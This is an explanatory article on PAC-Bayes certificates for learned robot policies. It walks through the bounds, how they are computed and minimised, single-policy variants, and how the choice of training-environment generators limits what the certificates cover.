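# PAC-Bayes certificates for learned robot control and navigation policies

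## What does a PAC-Bayes certificate say about a robot?

A PAC-Bayes certificate is an upper bound on how badly a learned robot policy performs, on average, in environments it was not trained in. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory, a part of statistical learning theory that uses a predictor's performance on old data to infer its performance on new data. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar and Goldstein, 2018) applied the theory to robots, and later research extended it from obstacle avoidance to indoor navigation, grasping, pushing and walking. *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2021) describes the trained policy as having a "certificate of performance on novel environments". According to a recent tutorial, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), roboticists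 now use these bounds both to certify policies and to train them, by minimising the bound.

### One certificate in full

Majumdar and Goldstein trained a simulated two-wheeled vehicle to drive through a field of cylinders without hitting any. From 100 sampled obstacle courses, they obtained a guarantee that, with 99% confidence, the vehicle's average success rate on new courses is at least 82.2%.

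An obstacle course is one kind of *environment*, which in this literature means everything outside the robot that affects a run. Here the environment is the number, position and size of the cylinders. For a drone it might include gusts of wind, and for a robot arm it is mainly the object to grasp. The environment also includes the robot's starting pose. A *policy* is the function that turns sensor readings, sometimes including past ones, into actions. The vehicle's policy takes 20 distances from a depth sensor and returns a difference in speed between the left and right wheels, which makes the vehicle turn. A *rollout* is one run of one policy in one environment over a fixed time, in this case five seconds. Each rollout receives a *cost* between 0 and 1. The vehicle's cost is 1 if it collides and 0 if it does not, so its average cost is its failure rate. The certified failure rate was 17.8%,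 which is equivalent to a certified success rate of 82.2%.

The guarantee applies to a random choice among policies. Majumdar and Goldstein wrote down 50 candidates, which differ in how sharply they steer away from obstacles at various angles. Before looking at any course, they gave each candidate a weight of 1/50. These weights are the *prior*. After running all 50 candidates on all 100 courses, they chose new weights, the *posterior*, which favour candidates that did well. The robot then draws its policy at random from the posterior. The name "Bayes" is slightly misleading, since the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. It can be any distribution, provided that the prior was fixed before anyone looked at the courses.

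The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the posterior P has moved from the prior P₀. For a finite list of policies it is

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(i) log( P(i) / P₀(i) ),

where the sum runs over the policies. If the posterior keeps all 50 weights equal, the divergence is zero. Spreading the weight evenly over ten of the candidates gives log 5, about 1.6, and staking everything on a single one gives log 50, about 3.9. A posterior that puts weight on a policy to which the prior gave none has infinite divergence, and the bound is then worthless. The certified failure rate combines the *training cost*, which is the average cost on the 100 courses under the posterior, with a penalty that grows with the KL divergence and shrinks as the number of courses rises.

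Why should there be a penalty for choosing? Because a policy that looks best on 100 courses owes some of its record to luck. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities. Suppose an engineer fixes a single policy in advance and tries it on 100 courses. At 99% confidence, the inequality puts its true failure rate at most 15 percentage points or so above the observed one. If the engineer instead picks the best of 50 policies after seeing the results, the allowance has to hold for all 50 at once, and it rises to about 21 points. The increase comes from a term log M, where M is the number of candidates, which Alquier calls the price of learning which one is best. PAC-Bayes bounds put the KL divergence in the place of log M. That makes them usable when the candidates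 are infinitely many, as with all possible settings of a neural network's weights, and it charges less to a designer who moves only a little way from the prior. (The version that Majumdar and Goldstein used is also tighter than Hoeffding's when failures are rare, which is how the whole certified rate could come out below 21%.)

To see how close the certificate was, they sampled another 100,000 courses and found a success rate of about 91.3%. The guarantee held, but it was pessimistic by about nine percentage points.

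### The reduction to supervised learning

PAC-Bayes theory was built for supervised learning, where a program learns from examples to map inputs to labels. Majumdar and Goldstein showed that policy learning has the same form once each part of one problem is matched to its counterpart in the other, so no new theorem was needed.

| Supervised learning | Robot control |
|---|---|
| Input, e.g. a photograph | Environment, e.g. an obstacle course |
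| Hypothesis, which maps an input to a label | Rollout function, which maps an environment to a trajectory |
| Predicted label | Trajectory of states and actions |
| Loss | Cost |

The second row matters most. Once a policy π is fixed, the robot's dynamics and sensors determine what it will do in any environment E. The policy therefore defines a function r_π that maps an entire environment to an entire trajectory. Choosing a policy means choosing such a function, just as training a classifier means choosing a map from pictures to labels. For r_π to be a function, the same environment must always produce the same trajectory. Majumdar and Goldstein ensure this by counting every source of chance, including random starting conditions, as part of the environment.

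The original theorem applies to any inputs, whether pictures or obstacle courses, as long as they are independent draws from one distribution and the loss stays between 0 and 1. The proof for robots therefore takes one line. Other results about supervised learning, such as bounds based on the stability of the learning algorithm, can be extended to robots in the same way.

A PAC-Bayes guarantee that assumes independent data can still apply to a robot, even though where the robot is now depends on where it was a moment ago. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) explains that the guarantee concerns the cost of a whole rollout, so each trajectory counts as one data point, and separate environments yield independent data however correlated the steps within each run are. A hundred courses therefore count as 100 data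 points, even if the robot took thousands of depth readings along the way. This approach does not work when a robot gathers all its data along one continuous trajectory, and *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* warns that the standard bound does not apply directly in that case. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a different bound for it.

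### What the guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that the training environments are drawn independently from a single distribution D, and that the new environments also come from D. Computing the bound doesn't require knowing D. In the obstacle-course example, the researchers knew D because their own program generated the courses, but they did not use this knowledge to compute the bound.

The cost must also be bounded above and below. Any cost with known limits can be rescaled to between 0 and 1, so this requirement is easy to meet for tasks that end in success or failure, or that have a natural scale such as the share of a course left uncompleted. It is harder to meet for other tasks. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that typical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, violates both the independence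 and boundedness conditions.

Finally, the designer must be able to compute the cost of any candidate policy in every training environment, usually with a simulator. Majumdar and Goldstein think running the physical robot instead is feasible for a task like grasping, where a failure does little harm. Using the physical robot requires no model of it. If the designer uses a simulator, the theorem does not restrict the model's complexity, so the model can include nonlinear dynamics, abrupt contacts or rendered camera images, as far as computing power allows.

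Given these conditions, the certificate bounds the *true expected cost*

C_D(P) = average of C(r_π; E) over environments E drawn from D and policies π drawn from P,

where C(r_π; E) is the cost of running policy π in environment E. The average over D is out of reach, because D is unknown. The certificate replaces it with a number that the designer can compute from the sample.

### Two probabilities

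The obstacle-course certificate contains the figures 99% and 82.2%, and it is easy to run them together. They are probabilities of quite different events.

The 99% describes confidence in the bound over random draws of the training set, not how safe the robot is. The *confidence parameter* δ, here 0.01, means there is at most a 1% probability that the sample of 100 courses is so unrepresentative that the computed bound is false. If many laboratories each sampled their own 100 courses, trained their own posterior and computed their own bound, in the long run at most one in 100 would get a bound below its robot's true failure rate. Any one laboratory's bound is either true or false, and no one can tell which from the training data.

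The 82.2% applies after training, once the posterior is fixed, and is an average over new courses and random draws of a policy. Suppose the vehicle faces 1,000 new courses and draws a new policy for each. If the bound holds, the expected number of collisions is at most 178, though the actual count in any batch of 1,000 may be somewhat higher. In the phrase "probably approximately correct", which gives PAC its name, "probably" refers to the training sample and "approximately correct" to the error that remains.

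The certificate bounds the average risk over the posterior, which Alquier distinguishes from the risk of a single policy drawn from it. A manufacturer might prefer to draw one policy and install it in every vehicle, and that policy could be worse than average. Because failure rates cannot be negative, the certified bound of 17.8% on the average implies that at most half of the posterior's weight can rest on policies that fail 35.6% of the time or more. This guarantee is much weaker than the bound on the average. Majumdar and Goldstein observe that safety-critical uses may call for a deterministic policy, and they left the conversion to future work.

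Keeping the two probabilities separate matters in practice, as Farid and colleagues show by comparison with conformal prediction, which uses past examples to calibrate a predictor to a chosen error rate. The usual conformal guarantee is a single average over both the training set and the new case, and it needs less data for the same margin. But in a toy problem with a target error rate of 5%, they found that predictors met the target on average over many training sets while many individual predictors missed it. A designer usually has one training set and deploys the result. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the chance of an unlucky training set to δ, which the designer can make smaller while loosening the bound only modestly.

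### What lies outside the guarantee

A robot can meet a certified average and still perform very unevenly across courses. The same certificate would hold whether the vehicle had roughly a one-in-six chance of collision on every course, or passed five courses in six without fail and crashed on all the others, perhaps because they contain a narrow gap that its steering cannot handle. Someone who can see that a particular course has a narrow gap therefore cannot infer from the 82.2% figure how likely the vehicle is to crash there.

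A PAC-Bayes certificate bounds the average cost across environments, so it does not bound the worst case. Rare environments contribute little to that average, even when the outcome is terrible, and a 0-1 cost counts a scraped wheel the same as a wrecked vehicle. The certificate also does not cover anything the cost leaves out, such as a collision in the second after a five-second rollout ends.

The certificate covers new environments only if they are drawn from D, the distribution that produced the training courses. Those courses had between 20 and 40 cylinders, so the theorem does not apply to a course with 60. If the training runs were simulated, the certificate directly describes the simulated robot.

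### Why anyone wanted an average

These are serious limits. Older methods in control theory aim for stronger guarantees, such as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a system can still avoid failure. Farid and colleagues object that such methods typically require an explicit description of the uncertainty, such as a limit on motor noise or a minimum distance between obstacles, and that these descriptions are often unrealistic for real surroundings. They add that the methods generally cannot give guarantees for policies that act on camera images. Some planners guarantee safety by always keeping an emergency manoeuvre available, such as a stop or a holding circle, which Majumdar and Goldstein think can make a robot extremely conservative. Others assume that obstacles are far apart, which is seldom true in practice, and it is hard to say what the corresponding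 assumption would be for grasping a mug.

Another approach is to model the problem probabilistically as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which an agent must act without seeing the full state of the world. The designer can treat the unknown environment as a hidden part of that state and, in principle, solve for the best policy. But the computation is formidable, and the designer must also specify a probability distribution over all the environments the robot might meet. Nobody knows how to write one down for, say, the living rooms of a city. The PAC-Bayes approach uses a sample of living rooms instead, which is easier to obtain, but its guarantee is weaker.

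The guarantee applies to a *zero-shot* task, in which the policy must work in a new place without any practice runs there. Earlier work on PAC-Bayes bounds for control mostly concerned an agent that returns to the same decision problem many times and improves, whereas Majumdar and Goldstein's robot gets one attempt per course. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning study the same task by experiment, and *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formally defines it, with one set of environments for training and another for testing. In one benchmark it describes, an agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game and then plays levels from the full distribution. The experimenters measure the gap between the training and test scores after the agent has played both, but a PAC-Bayes certificate bounds the score on new environments before the robot has entered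 any of them.

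## How is the bound computed and minimised?

The robot certificates start from an inequality that Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, put into its present form. Write C_S(P) for the training cost of a posterior P, C_D(P) for its true expected cost, and N for the number of training environments. If N is at least 8, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those environments,

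kl( C_S(P) ‖ C_D(P) ) ≤ [ KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ) ] / N.

The lower-case kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one of which lands heads with probability p and the other with probability q:

kl(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as q moves away from p, so the inequality limits how far the true cost can be from the training cost. All logarithms are natural. The right-hand side, called c below, contains only known quantities.

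Alquier states the inequality explicitly for all posteriors at once. A designer can therefore look at the data, try as many posteriors as time allows and keep the one with the lowest bound. The search adds no penalty to the bound beyond the KL term.

### Why the inequality holds

For a single policy fixed in advance, the average cost Ĉ on N random environments varies around the true cost C. Maurer proved that, when N is at least 8, the average of exp( N·kl(Ĉ‖C) ) over many such samples is at most 2√N. A convexity argument shows that, for a given mean cost, this average is largest when every cost is 0 or 1. In that case the average is an explicit sum that does not depend on the failure rate, and Stirling's approximation to the factorial shows that the sum is below 2√N.

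The prior does not depend on the sample, so the mean of this exponential over samples is still at most 2√N after averaging over all policies in the prior. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average for the sample drawn is at most 2√N/δ.

The proof uses a change of measure to get from the prior to the posterior. For any function φ of the policy and any posterior P, the average of φ under P is at most KL(P‖P₀) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under P₀. Setting φ = N·kl(Ĉ‖C) produces the numerator of c. Because kl is convex, Jensen's inequality then lets the proof replace the average of kl(Ĉ‖C) under P with the kl between the averages of Ĉ and C. The change of measure holds for every P simultaneously, so searching over posteriors adds no further term to the bound. *How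 Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) uses the same argument with any convex measure of discrepancy in place of kl.

Maurer regarded Markov's inequality as the loosest step. He improved the bound by replacing 2N with 2√N inside the logarithm. With 10,000 samples, a numerical bound previously known to be false with probability at most 1 in 100 is now known to be false with probability below 1 in 10,000. He also showed that the exponential average is at least √N for 0-1 costs, so removing the √N term altogether will require a different proof.

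### Three ways to get a number

The inequality limits a divergence, but a designer wants a limit on C_D(P) itself. The exact limit is the *KL inverse*, the largest q between 0 and 1 for which kl(C_S(P)‖q) ≤ c. It has no closed formula, but because kl(p‖q) increases as q rises above p, a computer can find it by testing values of q and narrowing the interval that contains it.

Two simpler bounds come from replacing kl by something smaller that can be solved by hand. Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)², gives the *square-root bound*

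C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √R, where R = c/2.

A refined version, kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q) for q above p, leads to a quadratic equation in √q. Its solution is the *quadratic bound*

C_D(P) ≤ ( √(C_S(P) + R) + √R )²,

which *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019) introduced as a training objective for neural networks.

Veer and Majumdar proved that the quadratic bound is tighter than the square-root bound exactly when the quadratic bound is below 1/4. The quadratic bound is below 1/4 when √(C_S + R) + √R is below 1/2. Multiplying both sides of this inequality by 2√R and adding C_S turns the left side into the quadratic bound and the right side into the square-root bound. They therefore compute the quadratic bound and use the square-root bound instead when the quadratic bound exceeds 1/4.

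Suppose a posterior has a training cost of 0.08 on 1,000 environments, a KL divergence of 2 from the prior, and δ = 0.01. Then log(2√N/δ) is 8.75, so c = 10.75/1,000 = 0.01075 and R = 0.0054. The square-root bound is 0.08 + 0.073 = 0.153, the quadratic bound is 0.134, and the KL inverse bound is 0.126. If the cost is 0-1, these bounds certify failure rates of at most 15.3%, 13.4% and 12.6% for the same posterior and training data. The next table varies N and the divergence, keeping the training cost at 0.08 and δ at 0.01.

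| N | KL(P‖P₀) | Square-root bound | Quadratic bound | KL inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.299 | 0.333 | 0.249 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.121 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.177 | 0.157 | 0.143 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.251 | 0.252 | 0.205 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.094 |

Using ten times as many environments cuts the margin of the square-root bound (its excess over 0.08) to about a third. While the divergence is small, it affects the margin less than the fixed term of 8.75 does. Even a posterior equal to the prior has a margin of four points at N = 1,000. At a divergence of 50, the quadratic bound is just above 1/4 and no longer tighter than the square-root bound.

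The choice of formula matters most when failures are rare. If the training cost is zero and the other figures stay as in the example, the square-root bound is 0.073, the quadratic bound 0.022 and the KL inverse 0.011, because the last two shrink in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. With 100 environments and δ = 0.01, even the KL inverse cannot certify a failure rate below 7.3%, even for a posterior that equals the prior and never fails.

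*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) derives two better closed formulas, one of which is C_S + c + √(2·C_S·c). In the worked example, the two formulas give 0.132 and 0.131, roughly halfway between the quadratic bound and the exact value.

### Minimising one bound and reporting another

Since the inequality holds for every posterior, a designer can minimise whichever bound is convenient and then compute the certificate with the KL inverse. In the extended version of *PAC-Bayes Control* (2020), Majumdar, Farid and Sonar minimised the square-root bound and reported the certificate computed with the KL inverse.

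The result is valid but may not be the best available. García-Pérez and colleagues point out that training depends on how much the training cost must fall to offset an increase in divergence, and that a loose formula can get this amount wrong. In the worked example, one more unit of divergence lowers the KL inverse only if it reduces the training cost by at least 0.20 percentage points. The required reduction is 0.25 points under the quadratic bound and 0.34 under the square-root bound, so minimising the square-root bound leaves the posterior too close to the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues also derived the gradient of the KL inverse, which lets a program minimise the exact bound directly. They tested this on image classifiers, where a run takes minutes. The robot papers discussed below predate this method.

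### A finite list of policies

For a list such as the vehicle's 50 steering rules, the designer runs every policy in every training environment and records the average cost C̄ⱼ of each policy j. The posterior is a list of weights p, its training cost is the weighted sum C̄·p, and the task is to

minimise C̄·p + √( [ KL(p‖p₀) + log(2√N/δ) ] / 2N ).

Without the square root this would be a linear program, and its solution would put all the weight on the policy with the best record. With it, the problem need not be convex, so a standard solver might stop at a local minimum. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this by fixing the size of the penalty in advance. They set the square root to be at most a number λ, which is the same as requiring

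KL(p‖p₀) ≤ 2Nλ² − log(2√N/δ),

and look for the lowest training cost within that allowance. The result is a *relative entropy program*, a convex problem with a linear objective and constraints that are either linear or limits on a KL divergence. Solvers find its global optimum reliably. When the allowance binds, the optimal weight of policy j is its prior weight times a factor that falls exponentially with C̄ⱼ. Both the bound and the training cost lie between 0 and 1, so λ does too. The program tries values of λ across that interval and keeps the one with the lowest total.

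For the vehicle, the cost matrix required 5,000 rollouts at about 0.01 seconds each, and the search over λ covered 100 values at about 0.05 seconds each. The whole computation therefore takes roughly a minute on one processor.

For the quadratic bound, Veer and Majumdar fix two numbers instead of one, the training cost and a λ for the cross term in the expanded square. They step through training costs between those of the best and worst policies and search over λ by bisection. To apply the method to neural networks, they draw a finite number of networks from a prior over weights, give them equal prior weight, and optimise over that list. Solving the optimisation took about a second, while running the networks in simulation took between 7 and 27 minutes for a drone and up to almost nine hours for a four-legged robot.

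### Gradient descent on a Gaussian

A designer can also keep the policy space continuous. The posterior is then usually a Gaussian distribution over the policy's parameters, with a mean μᵢ and a variance sᵢ for each. If the prior is a Gaussian with means mᵢ and variances vᵢ, the divergence has a closed form:

KL(P‖P₀) = ½ Σ [ (μᵢ − mᵢ)²/vᵢ + sᵢ/vᵢ − 1 − log(sᵢ/vᵢ) ].

Moving one mean by one prior standard deviation adds ½ to the KL divergence. This matters little for one parameter, but if 1,000 weights in a large network each move that far, the divergence is 500, and the KL inverse in the worked example rises from 12.6% to about 55%. A tight bound for a large network therefore depends heavily on a prior whose means are close to those of the posterior.

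At each training step, the algorithm draws fresh random noise ξ, forms a policy with parameters μ + √s·ξ, computes the bound from that policy's costs, and adjusts μ and s to reduce it. The 0-1 cost is difficult to use here because a small change in steering usually doesn't change whether the vehicle crashes, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Majumdar and colleagues substitute a *surrogate cost* that varies smoothly. For the vehicle, it depends on the smallest distance to any obstacle during the run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and is higher for closer approaches. They use the surrogate only in training and compute the certificate from actual collisions.

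Training on a surrogate cannot make the certificate false, but it can make it weaker than necessary. In ordinary machine learning, the surrogate only needs to be lowest where the real cost is lowest. García-Pérez and colleagues explain that this is not enough here because the bound adds the cost to a divergence, so a surrogate that changes twice as fast as the failure rate halves the relative weight of the divergence from the prior. To correct for this, they fit a function that predicts the 0-1 cost from the surrogate and use it to adjust the gradient. Practitioners more often multiply the divergence by a hand-tuned coefficient during training, and the same paper shows that a well-chosen coefficient can work as well.

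More flexible policies do not always get a better certificate. In the vehicle example, with ten continuous parameters and 100 courses, the trained policies crashed slightly less often than the mixture of 50 fixed rules, but their certified failure rate was higher, at 22.4% compared with 17.8%.

### Evolution strategies

Majumdar and colleagues estimated the vehicle's gradients numerically, which is affordable with ten parameters. A network may have thousands, and a physics engine usually supplies no derivatives. *Evolution strategies* estimate the gradient from costs alone. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

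gradient with respect to μ = average of C(μ + σε)·ε / σ,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and C is the cost of the perturbed policy. The algorithm perturbs the parameters at random, runs each version, and moves the mean away from perturbations that proved costly. It needs no surrogate: a single policy's 0-1 cost jumps, but its average over a Gaussian changes smoothly with μ. The estimates are noisy, so Veer and Majumdar test each perturbation ε together with its opposite, −ε, to cancel some of the noise. They used the method to train a prior and left the posterior to relative entropy programming.

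Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, minimised the bound itself with evolution strategies. The closed form gives the exact gradient of the divergence, but they found that it heavily dominated the noisy gradient of the cost, so they estimated both from the same random samples. They also kept the divergence small by freezing the network's weights and putting the Gaussian on only five or ten extra inputs that select among behaviours. The means and standard deviations they published for a mug-grasping robot imply a divergence of about 3.7. Training took about 3 hours for grasping with 500 environments on a 96-thread machine, and about 30 hours for indoor navigation, where the simulator rendered every camera image.

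### Estimating the training cost

With a finite list, the designer knows the training cost exactly. With a Gaussian posterior it is an average over infinitely many policies, and nobody can run them all. The designer instead draws L policies from the finished posterior, runs each in all N environments, and takes the average, Ĉ_S. This estimate may be too low by luck, so it needs its own safety margin. With probability at least 1 − δ′,

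C_S(P) ≤ the largest q for which kl(Ĉ_S‖q) ≤ log(2/δ′)/L.

The designer replaces C_S(P) in the main bound with this upper limit, and the final certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) uses the same correction for image classifiers and credits it to Langford and Caruana.

A small L loosens the certificate. Suppose the estimated training cost in the worked example is 0.08, with δ = 0.009 and δ′ = 0.001, as in Majumdar et al. and Ren et al. With L = 100 sampled policies, the corrected training cost is 0.226 and the KL inverse gives a certificate of 0.291. The certificate falls to 0.171 with 1,000 policies and 0.134 with 30,000, compared with 0.126 if the training cost were known exactly. Adding environments does not reduce this correction, because only the policies are fresh independent draws.

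For this reason, Majumdar and colleagues sampled 30,000 policies for the vehicle, and Ren and colleagues sampled 10,000 or 25,000, depending on the task. Running 30,000 policies on 100 courses requires three million rollouts. At a hundredth of a second per rollout, this takes a little over eight hours on one processor. That is tolerable when simulating a vehicle among cylinders, but much less so with a simulator that renders photorealistic images, because each rollout takes longer.

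### Random dynamics

So far, the policy and environment have fully determined the rollout. But real motors slip and sensor readings are noisy, so the same policy may succeed on one run and fail on another, even on the same course. Majumdar and colleagues handle this by treating the noise as part of the random policy. Each run then draws the policy's parameters from a distribution the designer chooses, and the disturbances from a distribution outside the designer's control.

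Training changes the distribution of the parameters but not that of the disturbances, so the noise has the same distribution in the prior and in the posterior. If parameters and disturbances are independent, the divergence of the combined distributions is the sum of the separate divergences, and the one for the noise is zero:

KL(P × P_noise ‖ P₀ × P_noise) = KL(P‖P₀) + 0.

The penalty is therefore the same as before, however strong the noise. But the training cost is now an average over disturbances as well. The designer has to estimate it by sampling, so the correction for finite L now applies even to a finite list of policies. The designer must also be able to draw disturbances from the right distribution, because a certificate computed with gentle simulated gusts covers only gentle gusts.

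### A certificate for one policy

The bounds above concern a robot that draws its policy at random, and an engineer responsible for a safety-critical machine may object to that.

With a finite list of policies, the objection is easy to meet because the inequality covers every posterior, including one that puts all its probability on a single policy. For the vehicle's 50 policies, the divergence of such a posterior is only 3.9. In the worked example, this raises the KL inverse from 12.6% to 13.0%, provided the chosen policy's training cost is also 0.08. The same approach fails for a Gaussian posterior because the divergence grows without limit as the variances shrink towards zero. Narrowing every standard deviation to a tenth of the prior's adds about 1.8 to the divergence for each weight in the network.

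For continuous posteriors there is another kind of theorem, which bounds the cost of one policy drawn from the posterior. Statisticians call such bounds *disintegrated* or *derandomised*. The idea dates from 2007, but Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, turned it into a training method, and Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, brought it to robots. They needed it because they wanted to compare a robot's record after deployment with its certificate, and the deployed robot runs only one policy. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the training environments and the draw of the policy π,

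C_D(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √( [ D₂(P‖P₀) + log( 2√N/(δ/2)³ ) ] / 2N ).

D₂ is the *Rényi divergence* of order 2, the logarithm of the average of (P(π)/P₀(π))² over policies drawn from the prior. The proof first bounds the kl between C_S(π) and C_D(π), so the quadratic bound and the KL inverse also apply here.

The bound for a single policy is looser than the bound for the random mixture for two reasons. First, replacing δ by (δ/2)³ adds log(8/δ²) to the numerator, which is 11.3 when δ is 0.01, more than the whole numerator of the worked example. Second, D₂ is never smaller than the KL divergence, and it is exactly twice as large for a Gaussian whose mean has shifted while its variances stayed the same. If the divergence of 2 in the example came from such a shift, the KL inverse for a single policy with training cost 0.08 would be 15.3%, compared with 12.6% for the random mixture. The gap narrows once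 the mixture's bound is corrected for sampling, a correction the single policy doesn't need because the designer can compute its training cost exactly with N rollouts. With 30,000 sampled policies, the mixture's bound is 13.4%, about two points below the single policy's.

The bound also restricts training. D₂ is infinite if any posterior variance reaches twice the prior's, so Farid and colleagues reduce any variance that reaches this limit. The theorem requires a deterministic training algorithm, so they fix the seed of the random number generator. It also covers only a single policy drawn from the posterior. If a designer keeps drawing until a policy looks good, the choice depends on the evidence and the stated probability no longer applies.

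An older variant avoids most of the increase in the δ term. It replaces D₂ with log( P(π)/P₀(π) ), evaluated at the sampled policy, and keeps the original log(2√N/δ). *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) still presents both theorems. Viallard and colleagues expect their own bound to be looser, but found the older one harder to minimise because its penalty varies so much between draws. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) uses the older form despite this drawback, to obtain a penalty that depends only on the sampled model and the data. Once a robot's training is finished, the variance during optimisation no longer matters, and the older bound may well give the better certificate.

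Two mug-grasping experiments roughly indicate how much the bound loosens when it covers a single policy instead of a random one. With 500 mugs and 99% confidence, Ren and colleagues certified a failure rate of at most 7.0% for a random policy, and Farid and colleagues certified at most 10% for a single policy, using a network with the same trained weights. The comparison is imperfect because the training objectives differed. Farid and colleagues presumably used one of the tighter inversions, since the square-root formula gives at least 14% with 500 mugs at that confidence.

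## How are the training environments sampled, and what does that make the certificate about?

Almost all the training environments in this literature come from a program that draws some numbers at random and builds a scene from them. This program defines the distribution D in the theorem. A certificate therefore covers only the variation that the program produces, and the guarantee holds only if everything the program keeps constant stays the same.

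### The generators

The obstacle courses of Majumdar and colleagues are a simple case. Each course has between 20 and 40 cylinders, with radii between 5 and 20 cm, in an area 10 metres wide and 8 metres deep. The number of cylinders and their positions and radii are all drawn uniformly. The three surrounding walls are the same in every course. The vehicle always starts from the same point, facing the same way, so the certified 82.2% does not extend to a vehicle that starts at an angle to the course.

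Several other experiments use objects from ShapeNet, a database of more than 50,000 three-dimensional models, and one places furniture in a house from iGibson, a simulator that renders realistic indoor scenes.

| Study and task | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues: driving among cylinders | Number, positions and radii of cylinders | Walls, starting pose, speed |
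| Majumdar and colleagues: grasping | ShapeNet object, mass (50–150 g), inertia, angle at which it drops onto the table | Approximate size; objects land upright |
| Veer and Majumdar: drone flight | Positions, tilts and radii (5–30 cm) of cylinders | The tunnel that contains them |
| Veer and Majumdar: four-legged walking | Slopes of the ground (0–35°) | Distance to the finish line (6 m) |
| Ren and colleagues: grasping mugs | Shape, diameter (8.5–13 cm), mass (100–500 g), position, rotation | Friction; mugs stand upright |
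| Ren and colleagues: pushing boxes | Length, width, height, mass (100–200 g), position, rotation up to 45° either way | Friction, target region |
| Ren and colleagues: indoor navigation | One of 293 tables, one of 266 chairs, their positions and angles | House, starting point, target |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Every simulated mug has the same friction coefficient, so the certificate would not apply to a greasy mug. The limitation is more important in the navigation study. Ren and colleagues open with the example of a personal robot entering an unfamiliar home or encountering new furniture, but every run takes place in a single house, called Sodaville, so their certificate is about rearranged furniture in that house. A certificate about unfamiliar homes would need a random sample of homes, and each home would count as one data point no matter how many times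 its furniture was rearranged.

In the theorem, a "novel" environment is a new draw from D, which can repeat parts of earlier environments, including their furniture. With 1,000 training environments and 293 tables, each table appears between three and four times on average, so a robot deployed under the same distribution will mostly encounter tables it trained with, in different positions.

### How many mugs?

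For their grasping study, Majumdar and colleagues picked 2,000 different ShapeNet objects at random, so every environment had a new shape. Ren and colleagues built their 500 mug environments from far fewer shapes. They split 50 ShapeNet mugs into three sets, for human demonstrations, training with the bound, and testing, then randomly stretched or shrank the mugs in every dimension to make many variants of each. They do not report the size of each set. The training set can hold at most 48 base shapes, since the other two sets need at least one each, and an even split would give it about 17.

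Whether the bound can then use N = 500 depends on D. Suppose D is the program, which takes one of the training shapes, rescales it, and assigns a mass and a pose. Its draws are independent, so 500 is the right count. But the test mugs have other base shapes, so they come from a different distribution and the theorem does not cover them.

Someone buying a mug-grasping robot would rather have a guarantee about mugs in general. For that guarantee, the base shapes are themselves a sample, and two environments made from the same base shape are not independent. If the gripper slips on a mug with a flared rim, it will probably slip on most of the rescaled copies too. The theorem still applies if the designer averages the cost over all copies of each base shape and treats that average as one data point. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, derive a bound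 of this kind for image classifiers. They apply random transformations to each training image, but the sample size in their bound is the number of original images.

Counting this way would make the bound for the mugs much weaker. The published figures imply a training cost of roughly 2% and a KL divergence of roughly 3.7. With these values and δ = 0.01, the KL inverse gives a certified failure rate of 6.7% for 500 data points, close to the published 7.0%, but 26% for 48 data points and 51% for 17. No single choice of D both makes the 500 environments independent and includes the test mugs.

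The robot successfully grasped unfamiliar mugs in 98.4% of 500 test environments. Splitting the mugs by base shape made this a harder and more informative test than a random split of the rescaled copies would have been. The result is good experimental evidence that the policy transfers to other shapes, though it also rests on a few dozen base shapes at most. The theorem's guarantee covers only new versions of the shapes used in training.

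### When environments cost nothing

Anyone with a generator can get a guarantee more simply, by testing the policy on as many fresh environments as computing time allows. When Majumdar and colleagues tested the vehicle on 100,000 fresh courses, about 8.7% of the runs failed. Hoeffding's inequality adds about half a percentage point to that rate at 99% confidence, which gives an upper bound of about 9.2% on the true failure rate, compared with 17.8% for the certificate from 100 courses.

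The certificates for cylinders and slopes are best read as demonstrations of the method, in a setting where researchers can check the bound against the policy's true performance. The bound becomes useful when environments are scarce because someone has to scan each building or measure each object's shape, mass and friction. A designer with a few hundred scanned rooms could set some aside for a final test, but that would leave fewer for training. With a PAC-Bayes bound, the designer can use the same rooms to choose the posterior and to certify it.

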